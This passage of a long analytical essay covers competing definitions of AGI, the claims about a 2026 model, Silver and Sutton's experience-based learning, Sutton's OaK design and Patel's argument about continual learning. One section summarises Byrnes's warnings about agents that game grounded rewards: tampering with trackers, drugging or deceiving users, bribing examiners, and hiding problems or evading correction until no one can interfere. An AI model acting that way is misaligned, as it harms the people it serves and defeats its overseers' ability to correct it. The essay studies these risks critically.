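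"Efficiently" is just as open to interpretation. ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes in an unfamiliar game, as a measure of how much experience the player needed, but doesn't count anything the model learned in training. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, would count it. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet, and would be more compact than a person while having read far less. One could reply that people don't start from nothing either, since evolution gave them a brain already suited to objects, faces and language. No one can measure how much of a model's pretraining corresponds to evolution and how much to schooling, yet the answer could determine whether a current model is judged highly efficient or extremely wasteful.

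### Adaptation and the artificial scientist

Pei Wang, who was working on AGI long before companies took up the term, defines intelligence as adaptation by a system with insufficient knowledge and resources. A real agent has limited computing power, has to answer in time and cannot know in advance what it will face, so it must decide what to ignore. Wang's definition excludes AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score in Legg and Hutter's formula, because AIXI has unlimited computation and never has to make that decision. It also excludes an ordinary sorting program, which does not learn from the lists it sorts.

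Wang's definition doesn't require any particular level of performance. A modest program that keeps adapting to its own experience could count as intelligent even if it did nearly everything badly, while a highly capable program that stopped adapting at release would not. The definition is coherent, but it largely separates intelligence from usefulness.

Michael Timothy Bennett also treats intelligence as adaptation, and sets a standard for AGI by describing it as an "artificial scientist". Much of a scientist's skill lies in choosing which data to collect. If the wholesaler's assistant found two old invoices that did include freight, the exceptions might depend on the customer's country or the date of the contract, or a clerk might have made a mistake. An artificial scientist would work out which other invoices could distinguish between these explanations, look them up and discard the explanations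 that failed. A model could do all this in one session without any change to its weights. In a research programme lasting years, it would also have to retain what it learned, though human scientists keep much of what they learn in notebooks rather than in memory.

Bennett's standard, however, is a better test of active learning than of breadth. Most people are not scientists, and a system could be an outstanding chemist but very bad at teaching nursery school.

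### Whether to give up the term

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues (2026), one of them the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, want to keep the emphasis on learning but drop the word "general". They argue that humans are not general. In their view, people are very good at what mattered to their survival and poor at nearly everything else, and don't notice because they share the same blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him.

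Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points are correct, and they hardly conflict, because Hassabis and Musk are describing a brain without those limits. Neither point settles how broad a system has to be before it can reasonably be called "general".

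The paper also requires a good definition to be achievable, consistent with its own use of "general", and possible to assess. By these standards, Legg and Hutter's definition is unachievable, those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent because they rely on human generality, and the one in OpenAI's charter is impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

The case against Legg and Hutter is weaker than it looks. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows roughly that no learning method beats another when averaged over all possible problems. That average weights every problem equally, including the vast majority that have no pattern to find. Legg and Hutter weight problems unequally, so the theorem does not prevent some agents from scoring much higher than others on their measure. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a finite amount of energy spread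 over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. But tasks can share skills, as when learning arithmetic makes someone better at invoices, payroll and tax, and the argument would be decisive if they had nothing in common.

In place of AGI they propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. That measure is sensible, and it directs attention to learning rather than to an open-ended list of tests. But "important" is as vague as "economically valuable", and someone still has to choose which tasks to time the system on. The goal is also harder to reach than most versions of AGI, since a system that learned every important job to the level of a good professional would not meet it.

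*The Relativity of AGI* gives a formal reason to expect this problem in any replacement. Angshul Majumdar's paper treats AGI as a property that a system has only relative to a set of tasks, a weighting of those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. If any of these is missing, "this system is AGI" is undefined rather than false. Legg and Hutter's formula is one choice of weighting among many. Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the weighting can make a system lose its AGI status. If the pass mark is 95% and a system scores exactly 95%, any shift in weight towards tasks it fails will put it below the mark. This is a good argument for publishing scores instead of verdicts. Another theorem shows that no procedure can correctly certify every system as AGI or not. That result is less worrying, because similarly no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program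 will ever crash, and engineers still test programs.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal under any definition. They warn that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things. They also describe a "goal lottery", in which researchers adopt a goal because of incentives and circumstance rather than merit, and "generality debt", which builds up when developers put off deciding what a system is for because they believe a general one will handle everything. They recommend setting more goals, making them more specific, and including more people in choosing them.

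The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has defended the term by arguing that a goal can be clear while it is distant and become vague as it gets closer. In 2007, "AGI" was precise enough to distinguish what Legg and Hutter were after from a chess computer, and people who disagreed about the details could still agree that nobody was near it. This is a persuasive defence of how researchers used the word for decades, but it also implies that the word becomes less useful as systems approach AGI. By September 2026, some prominent people thought AGI had been reached.

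### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI and left users to decide for themselves (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). His answer confirms that the AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement is gone.

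Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X, without qualification, that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong. A bigger problem is that he didn't define AGI, so his claim can't be checked.

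The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, tried to check the claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The society therefore compared Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks). For some of the oldest proposals, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. These included Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain.

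The society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a more capable internal model had produced the solution. Astra formalised and verified the proof. If AGI means a single system with broad abilities, only Astra's own work counts towards the claim about Astra.

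With this evidence, the main definitions give the following answers. The last column shows whether a system must learn from experience to qualify.

| Definition | GPT-6 Astra | Learning from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: broad, open-ended competence | Meets it, as did the models of 2023 | Within the context is enough |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most valuable work | Untested across most occupations | Not part of the definition |
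| Levels of AGI: at least "Competent" and general | Untested on a representative set of tasks | Learning new skills is one of the tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten domains | No score in the society's evidence | Required, across sessions |
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all computable environments | No verdict possible, because there is no pass mark | Required within each environment |
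| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | Falls short on one stated condition | Required |
| Wang: adaptation with insufficient resources | Depends on whether adapting within the context counts | Required |
| Bennett: an artificial scientist | Untested | Required |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: learns to exceed humans at anything important | Untested | Required |

Astra falls short of AGI most clearly by ARC Prize's standard. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve its ARC-AGI-3 games in a standard harness, where the model itself selects which notes to keep. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its hidden reasoning. It also used fewer actions than the typical human player on nearly every level, which is very strong evidence of efficient learning, though only in one kind of game. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and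 said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

Astra most clearly qualifies as AGI under the most generous definition. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language", because predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters it can attempt almost anything. He treats generality and skill as separate, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If he is right, Astra is much better than its predecessors but no more an AGI than they were.

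OpenAI's own charter poses the biggest problem for the claims about Astra. Astra can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, but these are only parts of valuable jobs. The launch included no comparison with people who do whole jobs, over months and across most of the economy. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the Australian magazine Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra.

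In the same article, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, offered to eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right that it would fail, but the failures would matter only under some definitions. A single failure could disprove a claim that a system earns full marks in every domain, or that it can acquire "any skill a human can". It would hardly affect a claim that a system can do most economically valuable work, since employers rarely pay for things an eight-year-old can do.

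Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". He pointed to a test he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which passing at least eight of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to develop the ten-domain definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Forrester considers several of the tasks in the Brundage test closer to superintelligence. The complaint is partly fair, but Marcus at least named tasks that a system could pass or fail.

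How fast these verdicts change depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI was already AGI because it outperformed educated adults on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim. Those based on learning new skills did not, and the best entry in ARC's 2025 competition had solved 24% of the private puzzles. A year later, Astra had nearly completed a newer ARC test in one of two harnesses. The paper called the economic definitions indeterminate because it lacked evidence that AI was replacing labor, and a higher score on a game doesn't provide that evidence.

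### When experience is necessary by definition

Under Wang's definition, AGI must learn from experience, and no experiment could show otherwise. But we can't infer from this how well a frozen model would do in an accounts department. Wang could still deny that such a model was intelligent even if it outperformed every bookkeeper in the country and made its owner a fortune.

Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, the same statement is a prediction that could be false. Developers might train a model on so many invented companies that it could guess most unwritten rules in advance and ask about the rest. But real workplaces might have too many of these rules, changing too often, for any amount of preparation to be enough. When one researcher insists that AGI needs experience and another calls this unproven, the first may be defining AGI rather than predicting what a machine will need.

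Even definitions that require learning do not specify its form. Legg and Hutter accept any agent that responds well to its history, so a long enough context would do. ARC Prize allows a model to carry notes from one step to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues want memories that last between sessions and are suspicious of external aids, but they test what the system remembers, not where it is stored. None of the definitions in the table requires a change to the weights, so the claim that AGI must update its weights while in use is empirical, even under definitions that make learning from experience necessary.

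## The case that agents must learn from their own experience

Silver and Sutton made the best-known empirical argument for learning from experience in April 2025, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They predicted that AI agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from data they generate themselves. Their argument does not depend on any definition of AGI. Silver had led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Sutton had shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for founding modern reinforcement learning.

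Superhuman ability is a different goal from AGI under most definitions. Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. A developer who only wanted an AI to do bookkeeping competently could agree with nearly everything they wrote and keep training models on human work. Their argument is strongest for discovery, because there is nobody to imitate.

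### Why human data might not be enough

Silver and Sutton begin by arguing that, in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used most of the human data that can still improve a strong model, or soon will. They say progress is demonstrably slowing as a result, but they cite no measurement of the slowdown.

They also think there is a limit to what a model can learn by imitation, however much data it has. Suppose developers had trained a model 5,000 years ago to reason about nature as the experts of the day did. It would have explained a flood as the will of spirits. A model from 1,000 years ago would have appealed to God, and one from 300 years ago to Newton's laws. People got from each view to the next by testing their ideas against the world, which a model that only imitates cannot do. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, similarly argues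 that a large set of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

A model trained on the writing of millions of people can combine facts that no one person knew all of, so it could probably surpass any single expert. But an untested combination is only a hypothesis. Few developers now rely on imitation alone, since reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about how much experience a system needs and whether it has to keep learning after release.

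The remaining premise is that self-generated data improves as the agent does. Under DeepSeek's group scoring, the model learns nothing from a question it always fails, but once it can solve the question occasionally, its attempts become useful training data. A fixed procedure for writing synthetic examples doesn't adjust to the agent this way, and Silver and Sutton expect a strong agent to outgrow it quickly.

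### Four changes

Silver and Sutton expect agents to change in four ways, which they illustrate partly with an assistant that looks after a user's health.

The health assistant would have a continuous stream of experience, following the user's sleep, diet and activity for months through wearable devices and adjusting its advice as trends emerged. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question about bad sleep and usually carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. Because the assistant would aim at long-term success, it could also recommend something with short-term drawbacks, such as a training plan that leaves the user tired for a fortnight.

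Its actions and observations would go beyond conversation. It would read sensors directly, and similar agents could also run code, operate a computer or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

The health assistant's rewards would come from what happened to the user. At present, a developer might ask an expert to read two pieces of health advice and pick the better one. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, because the expert decides before anyone has followed the advice. If some unusual advice works for reasons the expert doesn't understand, training will discourage it. A grounded reward measures consequences, so the assistant's might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. People can still supply grounded rewards if they report a consequence, such as how a cake tasted when they ate it, rather than predict one from the recipe.

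Finally, the assistant would plan with a world model. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, it would predict how each might change the user's heart rate and sleep, then correct the model when the predictions were wrong. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for this kind of thinking and expect agents to find more efficient ones.

The change to rewards is the most radical of these, and versions of it already exist. Cursor trains a language model on its users' reactions, relying on people's reports of consequences much as the essay proposes.

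### What AlphaProof learned from people

The essay's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems. Silver and Sutton say it started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by itself.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof works. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects any that are invalid, so no person has to mark the work. At each step, AlphaProof takes in what has been proved and what remains, then proposes a tactic, a small command that advances the proof. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. A neural network suggests promising tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a search program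 uses both to decide which lines of proof to explore.

Their paper also gives a fuller account of AlphaProof's debt to human work than the essay does.

| Stage | Material | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 300 billion tokens | Existing code and mathematical text |
| Fine-tuning | About 300,000 individual proof steps | Proofs written by people |
| Practice problems | About 80 million formal statements | A language model's translations of about 1 million problems in ordinary language |
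| Reinforcement learning | Attempts to prove or disprove the statements | AlphaProof itself, with Lean checking the results |

Much of AlphaProof's ability came from experience. During reinforcement learning, its success rate on unseen problems rose steadily from that of the fine-tuned model, which had learned by imitation. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest. A second system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to four of six (Google DeepMind, 2024). Their combined score was equivalent to a silver medal.

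AlphaProof also learned during use, by changing its network's weights. To adapt to a very hard problem, it trained on simpler or more general variants of that problem. On two sets of competition problems, this raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a long search without the extra training. The method needed up to hundreds of days of computing on a single chip for each problem.

However, a silver medal on problems that people had already solved doesn't show that a program can go beyond human knowledge. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, is better evidence, because its strategies in chess and Go were new to experts and changed how people play. AlphaProof also suggests that experience can run out. By the end of the main training, it had proved or disproved all but a fraction of its 80 million statements. It needed someone or something to keep setting it problems, whereas a program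 that learns a board game by playing itself always has an opponent of the right strength.

### Two concessions

A footnote in the essay defines reinforcement learning as adapting behaviour from experience "by any means", including adaptation within the context. By this definition, the wholesaler's assistant has learned from experience if a single complaint changes its next invoice.

Silver and Sutton also write that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation for everything they describe. They don't say developers must abandon language models. A current reasoning model would have much of what they call for if it were given a memory that lasts for months and trained on the measured consequences of its actions.

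So the essay is compatible with the view that reasoning models will become generally intelligent if they get the right kind of experience. People who quote it as a case against language models are usually describing Sutton's own position, which is much stronger.

### Sutton's case against language models

In the interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Sutton on why a language model couldn't be the starting point for an agent that learns from experience. Sutton answered that such a model learns what a person would say in a situation rather than what will happen. Someone who has memorised thousands of doctors' replies can produce a plausible one without knowing whether the patients got better.

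He also thinks a language model has no goal, because predicting the next word doesn't change the world. Without a goal, he argues, no answer is right or wrong. Prior knowledge is an early guess at the truth, so a model can't have any if there is no right answer. He therefore rejects the common view that pretraining gives an agent a useful head start.

The argument fits base models fairly well but reasoning models less well, because reasoning models are trained with a verifiable reward, which makes some answers right and others wrong. Patel pointed out that models trained this way had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton partly agreed, but said mathematics is a special case, closer to working out the consequences of assumptions than to learning how the world behaves.

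Sutton also said that language models aren't surprised by events and don't change because of them. Patel replied that they do change within the context, for example when a model notices that its approach to a problem is failing and tries another. That counts as learning according to the footnote in Sutton's own essay.

His remaining argument is historical. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton observed that AI methods built on human knowledge tend to do well at first and then lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle but always had been in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. AlphaProof looks like a counterexample, since it began with human text and proofs and then learned far more from its own attempts. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson describes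 one 70-year period and need not hold for the next.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton has a better argument for learning after release, which he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so every agent has to work with an approximation and keep updating it for the part of the world the agent is in.

*Reward is enough* gives the example of an early human, who might have been born in the Arctic and needed to know about polar bears and ice, or in Africa and needed to know about lions and mud. Nobody could have learned everything that every possible life might require. Sutton made the same point to Patel about employees, who become useful by learning the habits of particular clients and colleagues. The wholesaler's freight rule is also this kind of knowledge.

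Bigger computers may not solve the problem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in more detail, which gives it more to model. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* examines a setting in which an agent of any size is limited because it is part of the environment. A trading program faces similar limits, because its rivals run on the same faster chips and its own trades move the prices it is trying to predict.

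*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, which holds that large models trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same representation of reality. If they are, developers might eventually train a simulator good enough for an agent to complete its training before release. The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to if the platonic one applies to general laws and the other to local facts. A good enough model could capture how invoices work in general but not how a particular wholesaler handles freight.

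The Arctic example is also weaker for machines than for people. A large language model already holds plenty of information about both polar bears and lions. The information it lacks is mostly recent, private or very specific, and a lot of that would fit in a file. The big world hypothesis is therefore a strong reason to expect agents must keep learning, but it doesn't establish that they must do so in their weights. Sutton assumes they will, and told Patel that in a continual learner new information "just goes into the weights".

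### How OaK would work

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that could learn this way. An option is a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop, such as "walk towards the door until you reach it". The knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following its options.

Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) sets out five steps by which an agent would build its own concepts. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each parcel it delivers in an office building.

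1. It constructs a new feature from what it senses. Some combination of light, sound and distance readings might turn out to mean that a lift door is open in front of it.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, perhaps pressing a button, waiting, and stopping when the door opens.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will be afterwards, how long it will have taken and how much reward it will have collected on the way.
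5. It plans with these models. A trip that takes 2,000 motor commands might need only four options: call the lift, ride it, follow the corridor and hand over the parcel.

The cycle then repeats. The robot could combine "door open" with other signals into a feature such as "lift too crowded", and learn options and models for that too, without an engineer having to tell it that lifts exist. Sutton told an audience at MIT that learning is not enough and that an agent must be able to become more complex while it runs, according to The Tech (2026), the university's student newspaper.

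All the parts would learn continually, which raises the problem of catastrophic forgetting. OaK's answer is to give every weight its own step size, a number that controls how far the weight moves after a mistake. For a simple predictor, the rule is:

change in a weight = its step size × prediction error × the input to that weight

Most training methods set the overall pace of learning in advance. In OaK, the agent would also learn a step size for each weight, which controls how much that weight changes in an update. The agent tests its current weights on each new observation before updating them, so it can check whether its recent changes improved its predictions. A weight's step size grows if larger changes would have helped and shrinks if the changes did harm. A weight that encodes something dependable, such as how far the robot rolls after braking, should end up changing little, while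 one that tracks which corridor is closed today should change a lot.

OaK is still a plan. When Sutton presented it in 2025, he said that some parts would be finished if continual deep learning worked reliably, and that for others there were many ideas but no specific proposal. Deciding which features are worth a subtask seems especially hard, because a robot in a real building could construct millions of features, and nearly all would be useless.

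### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Both men now run companies based on these ideas. In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies, a startup led by the programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab with Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* adds that they are aiming for a trillion parameters. This is ambitious, since a single AI chip in a data centre can use hundreds of watts. Sutton and Javed also believe they can solve catastrophic forgetting by building on their continual backpropagation algorithm.

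Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has much more money. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and added six "cofounders" in September, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin), an announcement by two of the company's investors, describes a "superlearner" that would discover everything from basic movement to science through its own experience, with no pretraining and no human data.

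These plans contradict most of the essay's second concession. Sutton now says that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking". In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver said that attempts to reach superintelligence through language models will fail. He compared human data to a fossil fuel and self-learning to a renewable one.

Huang and Lin support the approach with DeepMind's results in Go. They say that removing human data raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. A gap of 1,300 points means the stronger player should win more than 99.9% of games. But DeepMind also made several other improvements between those two versions, and AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, had already reached about 4,850. The results are therefore good evidence that a program doesn't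 need human data, but much weaker evidence that human data was limiting its strength.

It is also unclear where Ineffable would get the problems its agent learns from. Huang and Lin say the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", and whoever builds that world has to decide what it contains. If it is a simulation, the big world hypothesis applies to it as well. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", partly because any simulator is much simpler than reality. The two companies may be relying on opposite assumptions on this point.

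Neither company appears to have published results from its own system. FutureSearch's forecast treats Ineffable's first result as still to come.

### From simulators to the world

Reinforcement learning has long succeeded in simulators, producing programs that matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these agents never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones with many vague rewards, and that this is partly why researchers turned to human data.

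They think the jump is possible now because agents can operate ordinary computers and because reinforcement learning has begun to work on open-ended reasoning. AlphaProof, the essay's main example, is weak support for this. Lean is a closed environment that checks proofs without error, so AlphaProof, like AlphaZero, does not make the jump. Sutton also told Patel that mathematics is unlike the empirical world, which weakens the example further.

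Another difficulty is getting one agent to learn many different tasks. Patel cited the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned many games, needed a separately trained player for each. Sutton replied that its designers hadn't tried to build a single player, and that a person's whole life is one environment that includes chess. He then said that nobody has good automatic methods for making what an agent learns in one situation carry over well to another. He meant this as a criticism of deep learning, but his own design needs such methods just as much.

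*Reward is enough* argues that a single simple reward in a rich enough world could produce general intelligence, without the vast collection of environments in Legg and Hutter's formula. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to navigate, understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and eventually run a company. The argument is convincing about what a perfect pebble collector could do, but much less informative about whether a learner that starts by picking up pebbles would ever get as far as founding a company. Silver and colleagues also offer no guarantee about how much experience it would need.

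Agents also gain experience slowly outside a simulator. The health assistant gets one week of data about a user's sleep each week. If it needed 100 million trials, the number of proofs AlphaProof generated, and each trial took one user a week, a service with a million users would need 100 weeks. A large company could do that, though the assistant would mostly learn about people in general rather than any one user. More users would not shorten the wait for an outcome that takes ten years to appear.

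Reinforcement learning has a standard answer to delayed rewards, called temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped to invent. The agent learns a value function, a running prediction of its future reward, and treats any change in the prediction as feedback:

feedback = reward just received + new prediction − old prediction

Capturing a knight may raise a chess player's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The player can credit the capture with those 10 percentage points immediately, before the game ends. Sutton told Patel that the same process could reward a startup founder for progress over ten years.

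Judging progress by predicted outcomes works well when the predictions are good, but the agent has to learn to make those predictions from actual outcomes too. A chess program can finish millions of games, while a founder may see only one or two companies through to the end and judges progress mostly by what other people have written and said about theirs. Human data therefore seems most valuable where outcomes take longest to arrive, which is an argument for combining it with experience.

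### Rewards that an agent can game

Another problem is that grounded rewards can encourage the wrong behavior. If the wholesaler's assistant earns a reward whenever a customer pays an invoice promptly, leaving off the freight would earn it more rewards, but so would undercharging everyone.

Silver and Sutton recognise that a fixed signal would be a poor guide to what users want, and propose a reward with two levels. For a user who asks to get fitter, the lower level might be:

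reward = a × (fall in resting heart rate) + b × (hours of sleep) + c × (steps walked)

The agent tries to maximise this. At the upper level, a, b and c change according to the user's satisfaction. If c starts too high and the assistant keeps proposing walks at midnight, the user complains, c falls and b rises. In the full proposal, a neural network makes these adjustments and could choose among many more signals. A small amount of human feedback would then steer a large amount of independent learning.

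In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way but thinks the reward scheme would fail dangerously. An agent could raise a user's step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker, or raise the sleep score by drugging the user. An agent meant to improve Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Byrnes argues that every combination of such signals has flaws like these, so choosing among them cleverly doesn't help.

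The two-level scheme could correct the paint shaker problem, because the user would notice, complain and reduce the weight on steps. It has no good way to correct an agent that makes the user feel satisfied without making them fitter, for example by exaggerating their progress. The upper level would reinforce that deception. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggested that an agent could respond to signs of human distress, and would stop if it began to cause any. Byrnes replies that an agent could also score well by suppressing the signs.

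Correction also depends on the agent accepting it. Byrnes concedes that developers can usually fix a badly behaved agent by switching it off and changing the reward, and he expects this to keep working for some time. But he worries that an agent could plan well enough to foresee the correction and avoid it, perhaps by behaving well until nobody can interfere. Silver and Sutton write that trial and error can often correct a bad reward step by step, but with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also think the time it takes to gain real-world experience may slow down AI that improves itself. That would give people more time to notice a problem, though an agent could still hide it.

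Byrnes supports his case with argument and analogy rather than experiments, and a list of bad reward functions can't prove that no good one exists. He thinks one probably does and is looking for it himself. But the burden of proof is on Silver and Sutton, who have only sketched their scheme. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that developers write reward functions in code, which can't easily express what a person means by "healthy". A neural network that had learned from human writing might do better, though using one would bring human data back into the part of the system that matters most for safety.

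Byrnes accepts that experience is the route to superhuman ability, and these points don't count against that claim. They matter more for how developers combine experience with human data. Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly kind to people because they pick up human habits from the text they imitate. An agent that learned with no human data, as Ineffable plans, would not pick up those habits, so its designers would have to put anything like kindness into the reward.

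## The dispute over models that do not learn on the job

Silver and Sutton want agents that go beyond what people can do. An employer would usually settle for one that does a job as well as the person now doing it. Researchers disagree about whether a model with fixed weights can do even that. Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known argument that it can't. In November 2026 he moved his forecast for superintelligence years earlier but did not withdraw the argument.

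### Why a capable model can make a poor employee

Patel's argument grew out of building small tools from language models to help produce his podcast. In June 2025 he wrote on his blog that he had spent over a hundred hours on these tools, which did jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. The models' work was passable from the first day but never improved, whereas a human editor who started at that level would have learned what the audience liked and stopped repeating mistakes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect developers to solve it within the next few years.

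He compared using a language model to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. The teacher sends a pupil away at her first mistake and writes notes on what went wrong, and the next pupil has to play from them. The comparison is fair for skills that nobody can put into words, but less fair for something like the wholesaler's freight rule, which fits on one line of a file. The argument therefore matters less for a job when good notes can cover more of it.

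In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel discussed how developers were compensating for models' inability to learn on the job. A supply chain of companies had begun building practice environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, because they could pick up Excel when they needed it, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. People don't rehearse every program they might use before their first day at work. Patel quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who likened spending billions of dollars on experts' worked examples to the earlier work on expert systems, in which engineers wrote specialists' knowledge into programs by hand. Millidge took the need for this effort as a sign that models still lack the core of learning that an AGI must have.

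Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said she had lately been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed why the biologist is valuable. Each lab prepares its slides differently, so a model would need retraining for each one. The biologist also does a hundred other small tasks a day that call for judgement and local knowledge, and some of them change by the next day. She learns from a colleague's remark or her own mistakes, so nobody has to build a training pipeline for each task.

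Patel also rejects the idea that AI is spreading slowly only because companies are slow to adopt new technology. Companies routinely hire skilled people they don't know and soon have them doing useful work. A model with human abilities would be easier to take on than a person, since it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and the employer would already know how good other copies of the model were. If models were that capable, he argues, companies would be spending trillions of dollars a year on them.

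One inference in Patel's December essay is weak. He took all the Excel practice as evidence that the labs themselves expect models to remain poor at learning on the job, but a company that expected much better learners in two years would still want a product that can handle spreadsheets today. He considered the reply that teaching a skill once, for every copy, is more efficient than having each copy learn it separately. He accepted this for browsers and other common tools, but thought people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

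### What Sutskever, Karpathy and Hassabis think is missing

Three prominent researchers have described gaps in current models that sound like Patel's, though each has a somewhat different fault in mind.

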